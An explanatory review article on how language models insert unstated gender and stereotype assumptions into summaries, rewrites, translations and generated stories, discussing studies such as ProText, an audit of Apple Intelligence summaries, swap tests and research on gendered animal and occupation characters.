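# Unstated cultural and gender assumptions in summaries and text written by language models

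## What is an unstated assumption, and when does a model have to make one?

People use large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to summarize text, change its tone, translate it or write a story from a short prompt. The output often contains a detail about a person that nobody supplied, such as a gender, a husband or a nationality. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of short English texts for testing this, includes an informal note that begins "the social worker was here earlier" and then discusses money for a ramp and shower rails at a grandmother's house. The note contains no pronoun for the social worker. In April 2025 the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to make it funnier. In the new version, the social worker "graced us with her presence" and later became "the nice lady".

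The social worker may well have been a woman, but the note doesn't include their gender, and someone who reads only the rewrite can't tell that the model added it.

An unstated assumption is a claim about a person or setting that appears in a model's output but that the source text or prompt neither states nor entails. The source text is the text the model has to summarize, rewrite or continue. A text transformation is any task that turns a given text into another, such as summarizing, paraphrasing or changing the tone. Unstated assumptions in transformations are a kind of hallucination, the usual word for content in an output that its source does not support. They are unusually easy to miss, since an assumption can be a single pronoun, which rarely looks like a claim.

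### How far a text supports a claim

A text entails a claim if the claim cannot be false when the text is true. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) gives the example of "The accountant ate a bagel", which neither entails nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel" because the accountant may or may not be a man. A text can still give stronger or weaker grounds for guessing something it doesn't entail, and it helps to distinguish four cases.

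- Entailed: "My mother drove me to the station" entails, in the ordinary sense of the word "mother", that a woman drove.
- Strongly suggested: "I finally got my beard trimmed" makes it very probable that the writer is a man, without settling it.
- Merely likely: "The nurse took my temperature" makes a woman the better bet, because most nurses are women, but this nurse could be a man.
- Unsupported: "The salesperson had a huge smile" gives no reason to write "salesman", as OpenAI's GPT-4o did when it rewrote a similar line in ProText.

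A claim is an unstated assumption unless it is entailed. The examples of the beard, the nurse and the salesman all involve unstated assumptions, though some are better guesses than others.

The nearest formal scheme is in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the sentences in a summary. If the source document entails a sentence, the document supports it, explicitly if everything in the sentence has a direct equivalent in the document and implicitly if not. If the document entails the sentence only when combined with knowledge about the outside world, the sentence is "Out-Dependent". If even the two together do not entail it, and the document does not contradict it, the sentence is "Fabricated". In the paper's example of an Out-Dependent sentence, an article mentions that Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters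 Tournament. A golf fan sees a paraphrase there, while other readers have to look it up.

Two annotators applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models. They labelled 74% as supported, 12% as fabricated and 9% as Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were fabricated or contradicted the source, and another 16% were in the grey area.

The nurse example fits this scheme badly. It is world knowledge that most nurses are women, but adding that fact to the document still doesn't entail that this nurse is a woman. The scheme therefore classes "she" as Fabricated, the same as a detail with no support at all. The beard would arguably be classed the same way. Likelihood needs to be considered separately because a purely logical test can't distinguish a good guess from a baseless one. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) uses the linguistic term "probabilistic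 enrichment" for inferences that rest on plausibility, and counts them among the reasons people disagree about what follows from a sentence.

Some guesses also depend on values. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deductions from the document alone, inferences that need some common sense, and inferences that need a societal or cultural value supplied by the summarizer. Even linguists find such distinctions hard to make. When they checked 770 summary sentences for ambiguities that would affect a judgment of faithfulness, their agreement was only about 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.73 after two experts reviewed the answers. The four cases above will be no easier to tell apart.

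### Gendering, misgendering and marking

Gendering means giving a person a gender when the source text leaves it open, as with the social worker. Misgendering means referring to a person by a gender that contradicts the one stated or the person's own. Singular "they" can make it hard to tell which has happened. In another ProText note, a Mrs. Thompson has plans ready and "they" will handle any problem. GPT-4o kept "they" inside a quotation and wrote "she" everywhere else. That is misgendering if "they" is Mrs. Thompson's pronoun, but closer to gendering if the writer used "they" casually, though "Mrs." already suggests a woman.

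Kotek and colleagues allow a rewrite to keep pronouns that match the cues in the source, use neutral pronouns, or use none, but not to introduce a gendered pronoun or switch a person's gender. They concede that "they" can misgender someone who has asked for "she" or "he", though their texts contain no such case. Deciding what counts as a cue is harder. One source text mentions "Regina's spouse" and how happy she will be "to see him", and Gemini wrote "Regina's husband". The researchers correctly list this as a neutral noun that became a gendered one, but the source already included "him", so "husband" is nearly entailed under the four-way division.

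Marking, unlike adding, means mentioning a trait for some groups but not for the group that is treated as the norm. For example, a model might summarize one profile as "an engineer" and another as "a female engineer", even though both profiles make the person's gender clear. Both summaries are accurate, so checking each one against its source will never reveal the pattern. It shows only when someone compares the two summaries.

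*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) measured an asymmetry behind marking. Given "A person prepared a meal", an early language model assigned a 93% probability that "He prepared a meal" follows, but only 24% for "She prepared a meal". Neither follows, because the first sentence doesn't specify the person's gender. The model treated "person" as meaning a man unless a word marked the person as a woman.

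### How a model comes to write "she"

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the model then computes new probabilities with that token included in the text. After "The social worker said that", for example, the model might give "she" 60%, "they" 20%, "he" 10%, and the rest to words like "the" (these figures are invented). The text shows only the chosen word, so a reader can't tell a 60% guess from a certainty. If the software always picks the most probable token, a common setting in experiments because it makes them repeatable, the model in this example will write "she" every time.

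Those probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, and so learns which words tend to appear together. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. This stage can also narrow the model's outputs to a few common patterns, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse.

### Free choices and forced ones

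English grammar did not require "her" for the social worker. A writer can use singular "they", repeat the noun, or rephrase the sentence to avoid a pronoun. People do this without much trouble. A ProText author who had to write about someone called Leslie without pronouns wrote a request for Leslie's new address that uses the name four times in a few lines. About the only drawback is that it reads a little stiffly.

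Some tasks do require a choice that the source didn't. "I" has no gender in English, so a long first-person message may never indicate the writer's gender. To turn that message into a news report, a model has to refer to the writer in the third person, which means choosing a noun or pronoun. In one such case in ProText, GPT-4o wrote that a "local resident" had announced "their engagement". In another, it made the narrator a man, apparently because the message was about hunting. It could have used neutral wording in both cases.

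Translation can take that freedom away when the target language marks gender more than the source language does. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) follows a European Parliament report in sorting languages into three types. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Hungarian have no gendered pronouns. English and Swedish have them, but most of their nouns are neutral. Languages such as Italian also mark gender on nouns, articles and adjectives.

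Turkish is the classic case. Its pronoun "o" covers he, she and it, and the news site Quartz once made a mock poem from Google Translate's English versions: "he is a doctor", "she is a nurse", "he is hard working". Dogs came out as "he" and cats as "it". Some Turkish sentences have no pronoun at all. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) gives the example "Biliyor mu?", which can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?". Google estimated that about a tenth of its Turkish queries were ambiguous in this way, and began to show a feminine and a masculine translation together. This change shows that the model had been forced to choose a gender partly because the product returned only one translation. In April 2020, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) defined bias as making a gender choice "that is unspecified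 in the source", which is the same thing as gendering.

Context settles which pronoun a translation should use in some cases but not in others. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tests this difference with 3,950 cases. In one, Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and a neutral Indonesian pronoun refers to whichever of them wants to be a professional athlete, so the expected answer is "she". In another, a king is Muslim, a queen is Christian, and the neutral Finnish pronoun "hän" refers to someone helpful and kind, who could be either of them. A 2023 version of GPT-4 got 89% right where context was supposed to settle the pronoun, but all the systems tested scored close to zero where it could not. Those open cases are a severe test because the reference answer is "one", as in "One is helpful and kind", which few English speakers would write. The Isabella case also depends on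 inferring gender from a first name. Rescigno and colleagues refuse to do that except for well-known public figures, so whether context settles the pronoun is itself partly a matter of convention.

A more recent case shows how much depends on the text the model is given. For *Preserving Ambiguity* (2025), Yim took 183 sentences from Kim Hye-jin's Korean novel *Concerning My Daughter*, whose narrator calls her daughter's partner "geu ae", roughly "that child" or "that person". The expression doesn't specify gender. Three OpenAI models translated each sentence on its own, without the rest of the book. In a sentence where the partner looks up and meets the narrator's eyes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o wrote "their head", and GPT-4 wrote "his head". When the prompt simply asked for a translation, the number of gendered expressions fell from 94 for GPT-3.5 to 85 for GPT-4 and 69 for GPT-4o, while neutral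 ones rose from 155 to 185. The models most often avoided specifying gender by using a noun such as "the child" or "the kid".

The published human translation used 123 gendered expressions and 123 neutral ones, many of which were the character's name, Lane. The translator, who had the whole novel to go on, mostly wrote "she" when using a gendered word. So GPT-4's "his head" adds a gender that the single sentence doesn't specify, and it misgenders Lane if the source is the whole novel.

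Italian grammar can require a choice of gender. "I am happy" becomes "sono contenta" if the speaker is a woman and "sono contento" if the speaker is a man. "Felice" avoids the choice, because it also means happy and has one form for everybody. "I am a nurse" is harder to translate without choosing a gender, because the ordinary word is either "infermiera" (feminine) or "infermiere" (masculine).

When a language forces a model to choose a gendered form, the model does not simply choose the likelier one. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested fifteen systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate, on sentences about people's jobs in Basque, which has no gendered pronouns. All fifteen translated the sentences into Spanish, and fourteen also translated them into French. All favoured masculine forms.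 Women hold 96.5% of housekeeping jobs in the Basque Country, yet the reported bias score implies that roughly 85% of the Spanish translations used a masculine form for the housekeeper. GPT-5 followed the real proportions best when translating into Spanish, with a correlation of 0.49. Spanish and French also use the masculine as the general form, so a reader may not picture a man. Rescigno and colleagues reject that reading for Italian and count every such form as masculine. They seem to be right when a single sentence names a single job, because a reader who sees a masculine form for "housekeeper" has little reason to think of a woman.

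### Why summaries and stories need different standards

Koupaee and colleagues call a summary faithful only if the source entails it, and they distinguish faithfulness from truth. By that standard, Gemini's summary would be unfaithful even if the social worker really was a woman. The evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) is stricter. It requires the source to directly support or "trivially" entail every factual claim in a sentence, and doubtful sentences fail. Ordinary readers are often more lenient. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) examined disputed claims in summaries of short stories. One recurring type was a very minor detail that the story never states, which many people found a reasonable assumption and others called unfaithful.

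Rewrites are less clear-cut, since the instruction may allow some invention. Gemini's comic version of the note also called the social worker the "Accommodation Inspector General", but readers can see that this is a joke and wouldn't call it an error. They would take "the nice lady", however, as something the writer knew.

The standard for summaries doesn't work for fiction. A prompt that asks for a story about a nurse entails no name, age, gender or home life, and a story needs at least some of them. If the nurse is called Sarah and goes home to a husband, the model has made no mistake. But if someone runs the same prompt a thousand times and nearly every nurse goes home to a husband, the repetition needs explaining, even though each story is fine by itself. A model's default is what it supplies most often when the prompt leaves a detail open. Finding it takes many outputs from the same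 prompt and something to compare them with, such as employment figures or stories by human writers. The choice of comparison matters because a default can match the workforce closely and still be far narrower than what people write.

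## How often do summaries and rewrites assign a gender the source leaves open?

The social worker's note is one of 640 texts in ProText. In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite all of them. The models changed a person's gender less than 5% of the time when the source used "he" or "she", but often added a gender when it used "they" or no pronoun. How often models assign a gender therefore depends mostly on the source's wording, and also on what researchers count as leaving the gender open.

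### How ProText works

A hundred native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote the texts, which resemble messages, emails and notes and average 66 words. The researchers told the writers to refer to the main person by a name (200 texts), an occupation (180), a title such as "Mrs." or "Dr." (130), or a kinship term such as "husband" or "sibling" (130). They also specified whether that word should be stereotypically male, female or neither, and whether to use "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for the person. The writers chose the rest, though the researchers encouraged slang, sarcasm, emojis and run-on sentences to make the texts more natural.

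The stereotypes come from lists of names and occupations. The researchers used US Social Security data and online lists of popular baby names for the names, and US labour statistics and an earlier study of which jobs people associate with men or women for the occupations. "Doctor", "scientist" and "manager" count as male, "librarian" and "customer service representative" as female, and "pediatrician", "novelist" and "teacher" as neutral. Some of these classifications are debatable, and the researchers expect the lists to need updating as names and jobs change.

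The design doesn't cover every combination equally. For names and occupations, the numbers of texts are as follows.

| Word for the main person | "he" | "she" | "they" | No pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, stereotypically male | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Name, stereotypically female | 0 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Name, neutral | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Occupation, stereotypically male | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
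| Occupation, stereotypically female | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Occupation, neutral | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The zeros are there because writers found mismatches such as "mom" with "he" confusing, so the researchers left them out for names, titles and kinship terms. This makes that part of the test easy, because if the source calls Ethan "he", a model will get the pronoun right whether it copies it or guesses it from the name. Only the occupation texts test what happens when the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype, as in a note that calls a firefighter "she". For occupations, the researchers asked for 40 texts that contradict the stereotype and 20 that match it.

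Each model rewrote every text twice, in separate sessions, for a total of 2,560 rewrites. One prompt asked for "a journalistic writing style" and the other for a more humorous version. The journalistic prompt encourages pronouns more, but the researchers saw similar behaviour with both. Neither prompt asked for a summary, so the results apply only to rewrites, although the dataset would work for summaries too.

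The researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to label the pronouns in the rewrites, then checked its labels by hand. The check was necessary because Claude was right only 43% of the time when it reported no pronoun for the main person, compared with 91% when it reported feminine pronouns. The lower figure is partly because many texts with no pronoun for the main person have one for someone else. Rerunning ProText with the automatic labels alone would therefore give poor figures for the texts that matter most here. The researchers also instructed Claude to ignore nouns, so only a person would catch the gender in a rewrite that said "the nice lady" but never "she".

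### What the models added

The low rate for texts with "he" or "she" is a success, even though the texts include easy cases. The rate is also low for occupations, where most texts that pair a stereotyped job with a gendered pronoun go against the stereotype. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could evidently rewrite a text about a female firefighter in another style without changing her gender.

By contrast, the researchers describe gendering as common when the source text used "they" or no pronoun, though they give no percentage in their prose. The added pronouns followed the noun's stereotype, with "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors. When the noun was neutral, as with "healthcare worker", the models added "he" more often than "she", but they also left the source's wording alone more often than they did with stereotyped nouns.

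Rates were highest for titles and kinship terms, lower for names, and lowest for occupations. In a blog post about the work, Kotek suggests that developers may have trained their models against the standard bias tests, which are mostly about occupations, and that the training didn't carry over to other words. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation, which Kotek partly concedes, is that "Mrs." and "husband" are more closely tied to a gender than "nurse" is.

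ProText makes this problem worse by treating any source with "they" or no pronoun as having no explicit gender information, even if it contains the word "husband". A rewrite that refers to a husband as "he" therefore seems to count as gendering. Under the four-way division in the previous section, that "he" is entailed by the ordinary meaning of "husband", and few readers would object to it. The highest rates in ProText are thus the weakest evidence that models invent a gender. The results for occupations and for names like Leslie are better evidence because those sources do leave the gender open.

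Kotek and colleagues conclude that models have become less likely to misgender people but "much more likely" to gender them. Their experiment supports a comparison between kinds of source text, but it can't show a change over time because they tested only two models, both from the same period.

The test is also small, and its two models have since been replaced by their developers. Kotek reports that reviewers first asked why the paper didn't include more models and prompts, and is "confident" that adding them would give the same results. That may be right for models of the same generation, but the rates for newer models could be quite different. If Kotek is also right that developers reduced these errors for occupations by training against them, they could do the same for titles, names and missing pronouns. The dataset is public, so anyone can test newer models on it.

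### Guesses about the writer, and other changes

Kotek and colleagues exclude from their main rates some further changes that affected 2.2% of the data, or about 56 rewrites. In some of these, the model guessed the writer's gender. GPT-4o rewrote the hunting message as a report that a local hunter "found himself in a confrontation" with a park warden. Most hunters are men, so the guess is likely but not certain. Another of its reports describes a barber's client who had "both his hair and beard trimmed". The researchers attribute "his" to the mention of a barber, but the beard is much stronger evidence, if the client mentioned it. In a few other texts, the models inferred the writer's gender from a partner's.

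ProText wasn't designed to measure guesses like these. Its writers had instructions about the main person's gender, not their own, and the 2.2% covers several kinds of change, so it shouldn't be taken as the rate at which models assign a gender to the writer of a message. Measuring that rate would require counting the first-person texts that give no clue to the writer's gender, and how many of their summaries or rewrites assign the writer a gender.

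Gemini also turned singular "they" into a plural. One source text says "They are not the best journalist", and Gemini's humorous version makes fun of "these 'journalists'". In another, the writer has just met Mr. Jackson next door and says "they seem fine", and Gemini wrote about "the Jacksons". Both are clear mistakes, since "journalist" and "Mr. Jackson" are singular. In a third, the writer called a roofer and "they" came quickly. Gemini wrote "these guys", which is less clearly wrong, because roofing firms often send more than one person and the source may well have meant a plural. Except perhaps for "guys", these changes don't assign a gender to an individual, but they do alter the number of people described.

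Some rewrites remove a gender that the source gives. One writer praised a florist and asked for "his card", and Gemini's version used "they". A male hairdresser and a male graphic designer also became "they". The researchers saw this only when the person's gender went against the stereotype for the job or the job had no gender stereotype.

ProText's rule allows all of these rewrites, because neutral wording always passes. Each is also defensible by itself, since calling the florist "they" isn't false. But if the rewrites remove gender more often for male florists than for female ones, florists will look more uniformly female across the rewrites than in the sources. Counting added pronouns won't reveal this. There are few cases, and the researchers don't give a separate rate for them, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

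### One pronoun and two professionals

Most ProText texts focus on one person besides the writer. The researchers had noticed that models can mix up genders when someone else appears, but their writers found texts with several people confusing, so the researchers left those texts out. *On-Device Foundational Biases*, an audit that the non-profit AI Forensics published on 12 February 2026, covers texts with several people, and tests summaries instead of rewrites. It examines Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that summarizes notifications, messages and emails on iPhones, iPads and Macs. The underlying model runs on the device and is small, with about three billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

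Each text in the gender test involves two people with different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. Kotek gives an example from an earlier study of pronouns, "The doctor called the nurse because she was late." The reader can tell that the late person is a woman, but not whether she is the doctor or the nurse. A summary can keep that open, as in "Doctor calls nurse about lateness". The summary "Doctor calls late nurse" contains no gendered word, but it takes "she" to be the nurse and so blames the nurse for being late. Someone who reads only that summary can't tell that gender had anything to do with it.

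AI Forensics found that 77% of the summaries tied the pronoun to one of the two people. Of those, 67% followed gender stereotypes. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* gives the examples of "she" for a nurse and "he" for a surgeon. The second percentage applies only to the summaries that chose someone, so it helps to work out the shares of the whole:

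- About 52% made the stereotyped choice (67% of 77%).
- About 25% made the opposite choice.
- The remaining 23% left the question open.

If the model had chosen between the two people at random, the stereotyped and opposite choices would each have made up about 38% of the summaries. Stereotyped choices were instead twice as common as opposite ones, which is a clear bias, but the model still went against the stereotype in a quarter of all cases. Those summaries are no more faithful than the others, because wrongly saying the doctor was late is the same error as wrongly saying the nurse was. Removing the stereotype alone would not reduce the 77% of summaries that chose one of the two people.

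Sources disagree about what the 67% measures. AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, describes it as the share of cases in which the model took the doctor to be a man, whereas AI Forensics describes it as the share that followed stereotypes across professions. The size of the test is also unclear. AI Forensics refers to 70,000 ambiguous professional scenarios on its project page, and The Decoder to more than 70,000, but both news sites put the whole audit at just over 10,000 summaries. The Decoder reports that 8,000 of those came from a separate test about ethnicity, which would leave about 2,000, far too few to cover each of the 70,000 scenarios even once.

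The discrepancy should be cleared up, but it probably doesn't change the finding much. If the summaries were independent, even 2,000 would be enough to estimate the 77% figure to within about two percentage points. The variety of the texts matters more. Seventy thousand scenarios are too many to write by hand, so they probably combine many occupations with a much smaller number of sentence patterns. A model that misreads a pattern once will tend to misread it again, so thousands of extra summaries of the same patterns would add little information.

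### Is an ambiguous text a fair test?

AppleInsider says the biggest flaw in the research is that AI Forensics built the texts to be ambiguous. Real messages may rarely contain two professionals and an unclear pronoun, and people who write to each other usually know who "she" is. AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are "synthetic constructions" and not "naturalistic notifications", and that real messages may be phrased differently, which may change how the model interprets them.

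The objection is right that the 77% doesn't give the share of people's notifications that contain such a mistake. It is the rate at which the model settles an ambiguity when there is one. Estimating the share would require counting how often real messages have this form. If one in a thousand did, to use an invented figure, the model would make a stereotyped choice in about one message in 2,000. AppleInsider points out that Apple Intelligence runs on hundreds of millions of devices every day, so even a rare mistake could happen very often in total.

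The test is still fair despite this objection, because only a text that leaves gender open can show what a model does when gender is unstated. In ProText, the models did well when the source gave the pronoun and badly when it didn't, so a test limited to clear texts would have shown almost no problems.

AI Forensics also gave the same scenarios to Google's Gemma3-1B, which has a third as many parameters as Apple's model. Gemma made unsupported associations in 6% of cases, compared with 15% for Apple's model, and 59% of its associations matched stereotypes, compared with 72% of those from Apple's model. If a smaller model can avoid most of these additions, the texts don't force them. However, these figures come from the audit's test of other social traits, such as religion and disability. They make it plausible that a model could also leave a pronoun ambiguous, but they don't show that Gemma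 does.

AI Forensics also tested the model through its own application, using the tools that Apple offers to outside developers. According to AppleInsider, this is close to what users of other companies' messaging apps would get. Apple's own notification summaries may use different instructions or filters, so their rates could be higher or lower. Apple is best placed to clarify this, but neither AppleInsider nor The Decoder quotes a response from the company.

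In one part of the audit, AI Forensics had the model summarize 200 real BBC headlines. The Decoder reports that the summaries kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69% of the time. Men more often appeared by surname alone, a form that earlier research links to higher status. Nothing in these summaries is invented, but they indicate gender less often for men, because a first name usually indicates gender and a surname doesn't. The objection about artificial texts doesn't apply to this result, though the difference is much smaller than in the pronoun test.

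### What happens when only the gender changes

A difference like the one in the headlines is hard to interpret because men and women appear in the news for different reasons. If politicians and footballers more often go by surname alone, and more of them are men, a summarizer could treat men and women alike and still use surnames alone more often for men. A swap test avoids this problem. The researcher changes only a name, pronoun or group label in a text and compares the outputs, so any consistent difference must come from that change.

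Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, wrote four simple summarizers to show how badly a plain count of gendered words can mislead. Each picks sentences from articles in a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail news, in which 62% of the gendered words are male. One picks sentences at random, and another takes the first three. The third, "Topic", takes more sentences from sports articles than from family articles, without looking at gender. The fourth, "Sexist", picks sentences with male words from sports articles and sentences with female words from family articles.

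Each program's score was the difference between the share of male words in its summaries and a reference share, so 0 means no bias. If the reference is an even split, a program that keeps the 62% share of male words scores 0.12.

| Program | Score against an even split | Score against the source articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| First three sentences | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Topic | 0.26 | 0.14 |
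| Sexist | 0.02 | 0.10 |

By the first measure, Sexist, the only program designed to discriminate, looks the fairest. The second measure shows no bias in the two harmless programs, but it still ranks Topic as worse than Sexist. In these articles, sport is associated with men and family with women, so a preference for sport looks like a preference for men. Separating the two requires changing the articles, because adjusting the count isn't enough.

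Before doing that, Steen and Markert set out what an unbiased summary would be. Some researchers want every group to appear equally often. Steen and Markert reject this for summaries, because a summarizer would have to correct imbalances in its source and would then represent the source less faithfully. They ask only that it not add any bias of its own, which could happen in three ways:

- Inclusion bias: a person's gender affects whether the summary mentions them.
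- Hallucination bias: the people whom a summary invents belong to one gender more often than the other.
- Representation bias: summaries of the same content differ in any way depending on the gender of the people in it.

They treat the last of these as a warning sign that may or may not involve harm. In English, some difference is unavoidable, since at least the pronouns change.

For the swaps, Steen and Markert took 683 newswire articles in which linguists had already marked every reference to each person. They replaced first names, pronouns and titles but kept surnames, and made 20 versions of each article, or 13,660 in total. In one set, half the people in each article were men and half were women, so a summary could include more of one gender than the other. In another, everyone in an article had the same gender. They tested BART and Pegasus, two older systems trained specifically to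 summarize, and three sizes of Meta's chat model Llama 2.

The inclusion bias score compares the odds that a summary mentions people of each gender from the article. If *p* is the probability that a person is mentioned, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The score is the higher group's odds divided by the lower group's, minus 1, so equal treatment gives 0. The results ranged from 0.00 to 0.04. At 0.04, a summary that mentioned 50% of the people of one gender would mention about 51% of the other. Steen and Markert conclude that gender had practically no influence on which people the models selected.

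Bias did appear in what the models invented. In one pair of summaries, BART called an executive named Melissa Levin the company's "first female executive", but when the same article had a man's name, the summary didn't mention gender. The article doesn't say she was the first, so that word is a hallucination. "Female" is true of this version of the article, but it is an example of marking because the summaries mention gender only for the woman.

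Steen and Markert's measure of hallucination bias would not detect this case, because it covers only the gender of invented people, and Levin appears in the source. Their measure of representation bias might. It tests whether each summary of an article is more similar to the article's other summaries with the same gender than to the rest. The researchers first replace names and pronouns with neutral placeholders, so only the remaining wording counts. The phrase "first female executive" would remain and distinguish the women's summaries from the others.

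Swap tests can detect whether a model writes something different because of a person's stated gender, but they can't measure how often it fills in a missing one, because the source states everyone's gender. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a male and a female version of each, and had several models summarize both. The summaries by Google's Gemma gave more space to men's physical and mental health problems and more often played down women's needs. A social worker who relied on these summaries could underestimate how much help a woman needed, even if every sentence was accurate.

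Summaries of the same records by Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. Both models came out in 2024, so neither the task nor the technology of the time made the difference inevitable.

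## Whom do models picture when a prompt leaves gender open?

The gender that models assume depends on the character. In recent tests, models made talking animals male far more often than female, but they usually made doctors and chefs women. When a question about an Olympic event didn't specify men or women, models tended to answer about the men's event.

### Talking animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a story in no more than three sentences. The story began "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) and the place (river, farm, kitchen or store). They ran each combination 50 times on each model at each of two or three temperature settings, which control how random a model's word choices are. This produced 23,800 stories.

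The opening gives no clue to the animal's gender, because the animal refers to itself as "I". The researchers chose animals partly because they expected developers to have trained their models to avoid stereotypes about doctors and flight attendants, but not about bears. They used software to identify the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels were about 95% accurate on 200 stories they had labelled by hand. In the table below, "neutral" covers stories that used "it" or "they" for the animal or only repeated "the bear". The last column gives the number of stories with a male animal for each story with a female one. It is based on the researchers' story counts where they give them, because the percentages are rounded.

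| Who wrote the stories | Neutral | Masculine | Feminine | Male per female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 4 |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 36 |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 19 |
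| All six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 11 |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 3 |

Most stories left the animal's gender open, but when the models assigned one, it was male 95% of the time. Only 513 stories had a female animal, and more than half of those animals were cats. Of the 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear.

The models differed a lot, even when they came from the same company. GPT-5.1 made the animal male much more often than the older GPT-4o did. In Finkley and colleagues' table, OLMo3 was the most neutral of the six models, but it had the second-highest share of female animals and the male-to-female ratio closest to that of the human writers. These results complicate their argument that the models' preference for neutral wording nearly erases female characters.

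### Were the models really six times less likely to write a female animal?

The human stories come from an earlier survey in *Bears Will Be Boys* (The Pudding, 2025). The Pudding, a data journalism site that worked with Walsh, invited its readers through social media and email and offered them a chance to win merchandise. To hide the survey's purpose, it told them it was repeating a 1980s study of "our predictive tendencies". The survey collected 1,327 stories. Among the writers who gave their gender, 578 were women, 413 were men and 46 were non-binary.

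Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than these people to write a female animal (2.2% versus 13.4%). However, the people saw only the river version, while the models' 2.2% covers all four places. In the river stories alone, the models wrote a female animal 2.8% of the time, about five times less often than the people did.

The setting affects the share of male animals more than the share of female ones. The models made the animal male in 32% of river stories and 46% of store stories. In the river stories, they wrote both fewer male animals and fewer female animals than people did. The bias is in the ratio of male to female animals, which was about eleven to one for the models and about three to one for people.

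The survey is a reasonable baseline, but it doesn't represent the general public. Readers of a site that publishes analyses of gender in children's books may be more inclined than most people to write "she" or avoid gender, in which case the gap between models and ordinary writers would be smaller than the one measured here. The Pudding's seven animals include a duck but no rabbit, while Finkley and colleagues report 183 human stories about a rabbit and none about a duck. This discrepancy is unexplained, but it affects only one animal in seven, so it can't account for much of the gap.

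People and models also used different neutral words. About 3% of the human stories used "they" for the animal, according to a summary by the University of Washington (2026), where the researchers work. The models used "they" only twice in 23,800 stories, and otherwise wrote "it" or repeated the noun.

Readers may not take "it" as neutral, though. Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011), which describes research on a century of children's books, reports that readers tend to interpret animals of unstated gender as male. Mothers often call such animals "he" when reading aloud. If that is still true, many of the bears that models call "it" will become "he" when a parent reads the story to a child.

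### Doctors, chefs and engineers

In stories about people at work, models have often written about women more than men. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, had GPT-3.5 write about a day in the life of someone in each of 66 jobs, around 30 times per job. Half of the jobs were stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, so a model that followed stereotypes would have produced roughly equal numbers of men and women, but 66% of the main characters were women.

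Doctors were women in 97% of the stories, and lawyers, dentists and astronauts were mostly women too, but carpenters and butchers were still men. Nearly all of the stereotypically female jobs had only female characters, so the model wrote women into prestigious, stereotypically male jobs but rarely wrote men into stereotypically female ones.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a similar pattern in ten later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of 106 occupations, they asked 75 times for the opening of a story and the full name of its main character, then inferred gender from the names. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. In stories by GPT-2 XL, a much older model, 82% of the characters were men. Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the reversal.

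They also ranked the occupations from most female to most male, and compared this ranking with one based on the actual US workforce and one based on people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the workforce. This can be true even though the stories have a surplus of women. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women are 5% of real carpenters and 85% of real nurses, but 30% and 100% of those in the stories. The stories overrepresent women in both jobs, but carpentry still ranks as more male than nursing.

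The largest audit, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), covers over 1.5 million short profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Each profile had a field for gender, so the models could not avoid specifying it by writing "it" or repeating a noun, as they had when writing about animals.

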